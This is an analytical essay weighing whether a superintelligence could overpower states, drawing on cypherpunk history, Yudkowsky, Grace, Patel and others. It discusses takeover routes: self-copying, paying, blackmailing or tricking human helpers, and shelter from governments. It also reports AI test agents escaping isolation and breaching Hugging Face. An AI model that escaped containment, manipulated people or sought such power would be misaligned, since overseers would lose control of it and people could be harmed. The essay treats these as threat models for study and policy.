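People who study the dangers of advanced AI are especially interested in whether clever people can defeat states. Many of them expect companies to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at almost all mental work, and fear that its goals might conflict with human survival. Such a system would begin with no army, territory or legal rights. How dangerous it would be depends partly on how far intelligence can make up for lacking these. The cypherpunks' earlier predictions relied heavily on cleverness making up for a lack of physical power.

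Some of the first people to worry about superintelligence shared a mailing list with cypherpunks. It belonged to the Extropians, a group of libertarian technology enthusiasts. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable archive, counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years, on subjects including AI, Mars and freezing the dead. Members included Wei Dai; Hal Finney, a cypherpunk who had helped develop PGP; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); the philosopher Nick Bostrom; and the economist Robin Hanson. A comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, apparently by the Extropians' founder Max More, credits Finney and several other members with creating Bitcoin, though nobody has established this.

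Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows Dai posting mainly to the cypherpunks until 1996, to the Extropians from 1997, to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, from 2002, and to LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started, from 2009. It also lists an undated text from his website about a game in which the smarter players lose. Members of this circle disagreed about AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky later debated at length how suddenly it might overtake people, and researchers still dispute whether superior intelligence would defeat human institutions.

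### Where guns came from

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an early MIRI essay, Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate intelligence when they say that an AI without a robot body can do nothing interesting over the internet. He compares them to an observer of evolution seeing the first humans. Animals had competed for ages with claws, shells and venom, and no species had won outright. Humans had soft fingers, no armour and bodies that could not melt metal. The observer would not have expected them to set off a nuclear explosion or alter DNA and, being used to the pace of evolution, would have expected them to take at least ten million years to learn to fly.

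He also answers the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun. He replies that human minds invented guns, as they invented the money that sceptics think an AI could never obtain. On this view, physical power is largely a product of earlier cleverness.

The essay makes a good case that intelligence can produce force, given time, materials and cooperation. Intelligence also produced every filter and jammer that states have used against evaders. But an Iranian engineer may understand a rifle better than the officer holding it and still be arrested. The essay does not show how quickly a newcomer could produce force while armed people were trying to stop it.

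Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use the chess champion Magnus Carlsen to explain what greater intelligence means. Carlsen would probably beat an ordinary player even if he started without a rook, and the wider the gap in skill, the more pieces he could give up and still win.

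They call Alice "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob in some domain if Bob cannot predict any way in which she is failing to reach her goals. Carlsen is efficient in this sense relative to most people, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. Alice need not be perfect to be efficient. They concede that even a superintelligence could not calculate exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but say people could not tell whether its estimate was too high or too low. They conclude that people who think they could find a winning move against a superintelligence are mistaken, and that nobody should build one.

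Chess also shows that superior skill cannot overcome every material disadvantage. A beginner who has learned the standard method can checkmate Carlsen if she has a king and a queen and he has only a king, even if he sees every move coming. Much of a state's physical power similarly lies in depriving opponents of the means to act, as Iran did when it closed its gateway. But the rules of chess are fixed, while a superintelligence might discover weapons, materials or software flaws unknown to its opponents.

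The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book, which are that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The contests between evaders and states are relevant mainly to the first premise, and they offer no evidence about what a superintelligence would want. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's central thesis is unproven.

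### Stalin, steam engines and von Neumann

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he thinks arguments like Yudkowsky's make that mistake. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people hold rather little power, since physicists do not run the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

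The chess definition avoids part of this problem, because it judges players by what they achieve with the pieces they have. Stalin, a cobbler's son, does well by that standard too, although his talent was for managing officials and frightening rivals. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have such political talents, but he doubts that training a system to write code is a good way to produce them.

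Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had already made a more detailed version of this argument. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an American of average ability who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to other people's discoveries and to a society that lets him trade with strangers. Grace concludes that we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to match what a whole society achieves. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

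This is the best reply to the point about guns. Human minds invented guns, but it took many minds and several centuries, and no inventor could have done it alone while the people around him tried to stop him. Grace adds that people might not give an AI the things a human genius gets from society, such as legal rights, wages or a position of trust. She wrote this in August 2022, before ChatGPT. Companies have since readily connected AI systems to other software and the internet, so this restraint looks weaker than it did.

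### Problems that are too hard

Greater intelligence helps little or not at all with some tasks. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and Grace doubts that an AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. She calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom" and guesses that there is a lot of it overall.

Hanania bases his argument in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* on such limits, though he calls himself a complete novice on AI and says his confidence is low. The title refers to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Hanania thinks no amount of intelligence could make Xi Jinping resign, move to America and dream of playing for the Kansas City Chiefs. Societies are also very hard to predict. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2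 pairs, so three people form three pairs, six form 15, and a city of a million forms about 500 billion.

An AI could not practise taking over the world the way a chess program practises chess, because it would have to control the world first. It might instead advance a step at a time, starting with the company that made it. But Hanania expects each step to be harder than the last, which would give people time to adjust and build rival AIs. An AI intelligent enough to foresee these obstacles might decide against a takeover and just make the paperclip company more efficient.

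The Xi example proves less than it seems to, because it specifies the method as well as the result. Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh even though nobody had made her want to leave, and someone can cut off a city's electricity without understanding 500 billion relationships. Hanania's point about time is stronger, since a slow advance would give governments a chance to learn, as Russia's government did between its two attempts to block Telegram.

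Other sceptics stress the material world. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* argues that a machine might design a better mousetrap but could not make one by thinking. The New Atlantis' *AI Can’t Beat Stupid* attributes fear of AI to "intellectuals enamored of intellect" and cites Vladimir Putin, who planned his invasion of Ukraine largely alone and in secret. His failure is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because he sidelined his military advisers and a better planner would presumably have listened to them.

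Arvind Narayanan, who had blamed the failure of the crypto dream on a lack of demand, is sceptical for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. They think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent and that control will stay with people and organisations. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, says the main disagreement is over whether capability leads to power. People who fear superintelligence expect that it will, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions, incentives and regulation to prevent it.

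*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual, and denies that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Narayanan's earlier point about weak demand does not apply to AI, because companies and governments very much want it.

### An argument from the cypherpunks' defeats

None of these sceptics relies on the history of encryption and censorship, but it seems to offer them an argument with three premises:

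1. Clever people fought states for control of digital networks and lost.
2. They lost because force outweighs cleverness.
3. Force still outweighs cleverness when the gap in ability is much larger.

If all three are true, governments should be able to contain a superintelligence.

Clever people have mostly failed to free whole populations from state control of networks, but individuals have often evaded it. An expert in China can stay connected for most of the year, and Telegram outlasted its first Russian ban. The cypherpunks wanted whole populations to escape, but an AI might need much less. If one copy got beyond its developer's control and found computers to run on, it could make more copies without waiting for the public to install anything. The fear, inconvenience and lack of interest that keep most Chinese internet users behind the firewall would not hold back software. The success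 of individual evaders may therefore be the part of the record that matters most for AI.

Force alone also explains only some of the defeats. It was decisive when Iran closed its gateway, but Russia also needed better engineering to improve its filters, and most of the students in the Beijing experiment had little interest in banned news at first. States won partly through their own cleverness, or because few people were resisting. An adversary that outclassed all their engineers would remove some of that advantage.

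### Why small gaps say little about large ones

The premise about larger gaps in intelligence is the hardest to defend, because every contest so far has been between humans. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view often say that all humans are nearly equal in ability, so their successes and failures are weak evidence about something far more intelligent.

Grace disputes this, using chess ratings. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points a game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, so the worst would score one point in roughly 100,000 games against the best. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997, taking about four decades to cross the human range. She argues that if intelligence mattered as much for power as it does for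 chess, clever people should control far more than they do. She cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

Grace may be right about the whole human range, but the contests with states involved much narrower gaps in intelligence. The programmers who built Snowflake and the engineers who built the Great Firewall could have been university classmates. The only familiar contest with a very large gap is between humans and other animals, and its results are mixed. Humans keep lions in zoos but have not eradicated mosquitoes, and Grace notes that elephants do not rule gnats.

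A simple model shows why the record cannot settle the matter. Suppose each side gets a score based on its skill and its force, and the side with the higher score wins. The score might be the sum of the two, so that skill can replace force, or their product, so that skill only makes existing force more effective. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Contest | Adversary's skill and force | State's skill and force | Scores if they add | Scores if they multiply |
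|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evader | 10 and 1 | 8 and 20 | 11 to 28, state wins | 10 to 160, state wins |
| Superintelligence alone | 50 and 1 | 8 and 20 | 51 to 28, AI wins | 50 to 160, state wins |
| Superintelligence with human helpers | 50 and 4 | 8 and 20 | 54 to 28, AI wins | 200 to 160, AI wins |
| The same, against a state with its own AI | 50 and 4 | 40 and 20 | 54 to 60, state wins | 200 to 800, state wins |

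A human evader loses under both the adding rule and the multiplying rule, so contests with human evaders can't show which is correct. The two rules give opposite results for a lone superintelligence. Yudkowsky's chess example resembles the adding rule, and Patel's view of power is closer to the multiplying rule. Under the multiplying rule, a few units of force help a superintelligence more than a great deal of extra skill, so much depends on what it could acquire and whether states could prevent that.

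### Copies and the computers they run on

States have usually put pressure on evaders through their bodies, phones and families, but an AI has no relatives for the police to summon. It can also copy itself. A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing the same goals in ways people might struggle to prevent or even detect. Another reader argued that a single AI is already a collective, because its copies can share memories directly. If so, Patel's and Grace's point that groups hold more power than individuals is less reassuring than it first seems.

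Grace concedes much of this. She thinks AI systems would probably coordinate better than people do, and that the outcome depends on how much mental work they can do in total. Systems that together slightly surpassed von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could. Identical copies would share the same weaknesses, as Chinese airport sellers that use the same software do, but a state that destroyed one copy would not have destroyed the others.

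But every copy needs a computer. Devereaux's point about the owners of cryptocurrency also applies to a large AI, which physically depends on specialised chips and electricity. Thousands of chips are harder to hide than a person or a satellite dish. An AI that could run well on ordinary computers, as Bitcoin's ledger software does, would be much harder to remove.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. Software can therefore already reach other organisations' computers without a human directing it. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after the intrusion ended. However, OpenAI still controlled the computers the agents ran on and could stop them there.

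In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) points to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that he says can find critical flaws in every operating system and browser. He concludes that AI is already a potential danger on the scale of a state, though not quite an actual power on that scale.

A government that can switch off an AI may still be unwilling to. May thought no country could do without the network, and companies that come to depend on AI might make the same argument about it. Iran could bear a long shutdown partly because it had a domestic network to use instead. A country would probably need a similar substitute before it could turn off an AI that ran its hospitals and power stations.

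### Help from people and governments

An AI could acquire physical power by getting people to act for it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that it could pay, blackmail or trick them, or simply ask. Crime bosses have run their empires from prison, and when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, many users demanded it back, although it had only flattered them. An AI's mistake also led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that a capable AI could take over robots.

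The crime boss is a weaker example than they suggest. He gained his reputation, money and loyal followers while he was free, and his influence has not got him out of prison. The Telegram channel that directed Belarusian crowds from abroad did not bring down Lukashenko. Helpers can also be arrested, so an AI that relied on them would share many of the weaknesses of a human resistance movement. It would do better if its helpers did not know whom they were working for, or if it could win over soldiers, as protesters have sometimes done without any technology.

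A government would be a much more valuable ally. If it found a fugitive AI useful for breaking into its enemies' computers, it might shelter the AI as Russia has sheltered ransomware gangs. The contest would then be between two states, and the record of individuals against states would have little bearing on it.

States can also use AI against an adversary. Grace argues that people should compare an advanced AI with humans who have the best tools of their time, which would narrow the gap between the two. Censors who use Geedge's trained filters already do this on a small scale. But if a state needed an equally capable AI to defend itself, it would also have to trust that AI, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build a trustworthy one. Relying on AI for defense seems safest while the state's systems are still simple enough to check.

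An early forecast about AI and censorship overlooked how the state might respond. Reason's *Maybe A.I. Will Be a Threat—To Governments* reports that Fang Binxing, the Great Firewall architect who co-founded Geedge, called AI systems that generate text a big challenge to governments. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted that the firewall would collapse because Chinese people would want the best systems and China could not censor them. The firewall has not collapsed, and Chinese companies have built capable AI systems of their own. Cowen was right about the demand, since the proxy services known as airports sell access to ChatGPT.

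### Stopping the people who would build it

Yudkowsky doubts that force could stop a superintelligence, but he relies on force to stop people from building one. These positions are consistent because the builders would be human and would need large buildings full of equipment. The record of humans against states therefore applies directly to his proposal, without any assumption about adversaries more capable than humans.

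He wants a treaty that would collect the expensive chips used to train and run large AIs in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He openly calls this force, but the force of law, which people can predict and avoid. The treaty would have to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the planet. He argues that violence by individuals cannot help, partly because others would replace any company or researcher they stopped. If North Korea built an unsupervised data centre with stolen chips and diplomacy failed, he would have other countries destroy it with conventional weapons.

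States have a good record against physical targets such as data centres. China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining, for example, quickly closed most of the mines. A data centre is much easier to find than an encrypted message, and one company, Nvidia, supplies so many of the chips that Yudkowsky treats its output as the limit on the whole industry. Nvidia fits Goldsmith and Wu's description of an intermediary that governments can put pressure on.

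After the same crackdown, many of the machines went abroad, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that a ban in one country is not enough, and some mining continued inside China. A financial regulator might accept that, but Yudkowsky could not, because he thinks a single unsupervised project could kill everyone. His ban would have to stop every determined evader, while states have usually settled for controlling most people. Its targets would at least be organisations spending billions of dollars, which are easier to watch than a student with a VPN.

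Governments would also have to give up something they want. China had few reasons to protect Bitcoin miners, but both China and the United States hope to gain from AI. Yudkowsky answers with the example of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring them, but the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against their spread while remaining enemies. This is good evidence that rivals can slow a dangerous technology without a world dictatorship, but weaker evidence that they can stop one completely, since by his own account North Korea probably has around 50 nuclear bombs.

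Controlling hardware is also more useful before an AI exists than afterwards. A finished model is a set of files, and the cypherpunks were largely right that nobody can recall a file once enough people have copied it. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*, a bill before Congress would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down autonomous systems. But a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy on someone else's computer. Governments could still limit what a thief did with the copy while running it required a large data centre. Cowen asked what would happen once a single graphics chip was enough to train a good model and a phone could hold it. Inspectors would then have to search phones, as police did in Urumqi, instead of data centres.
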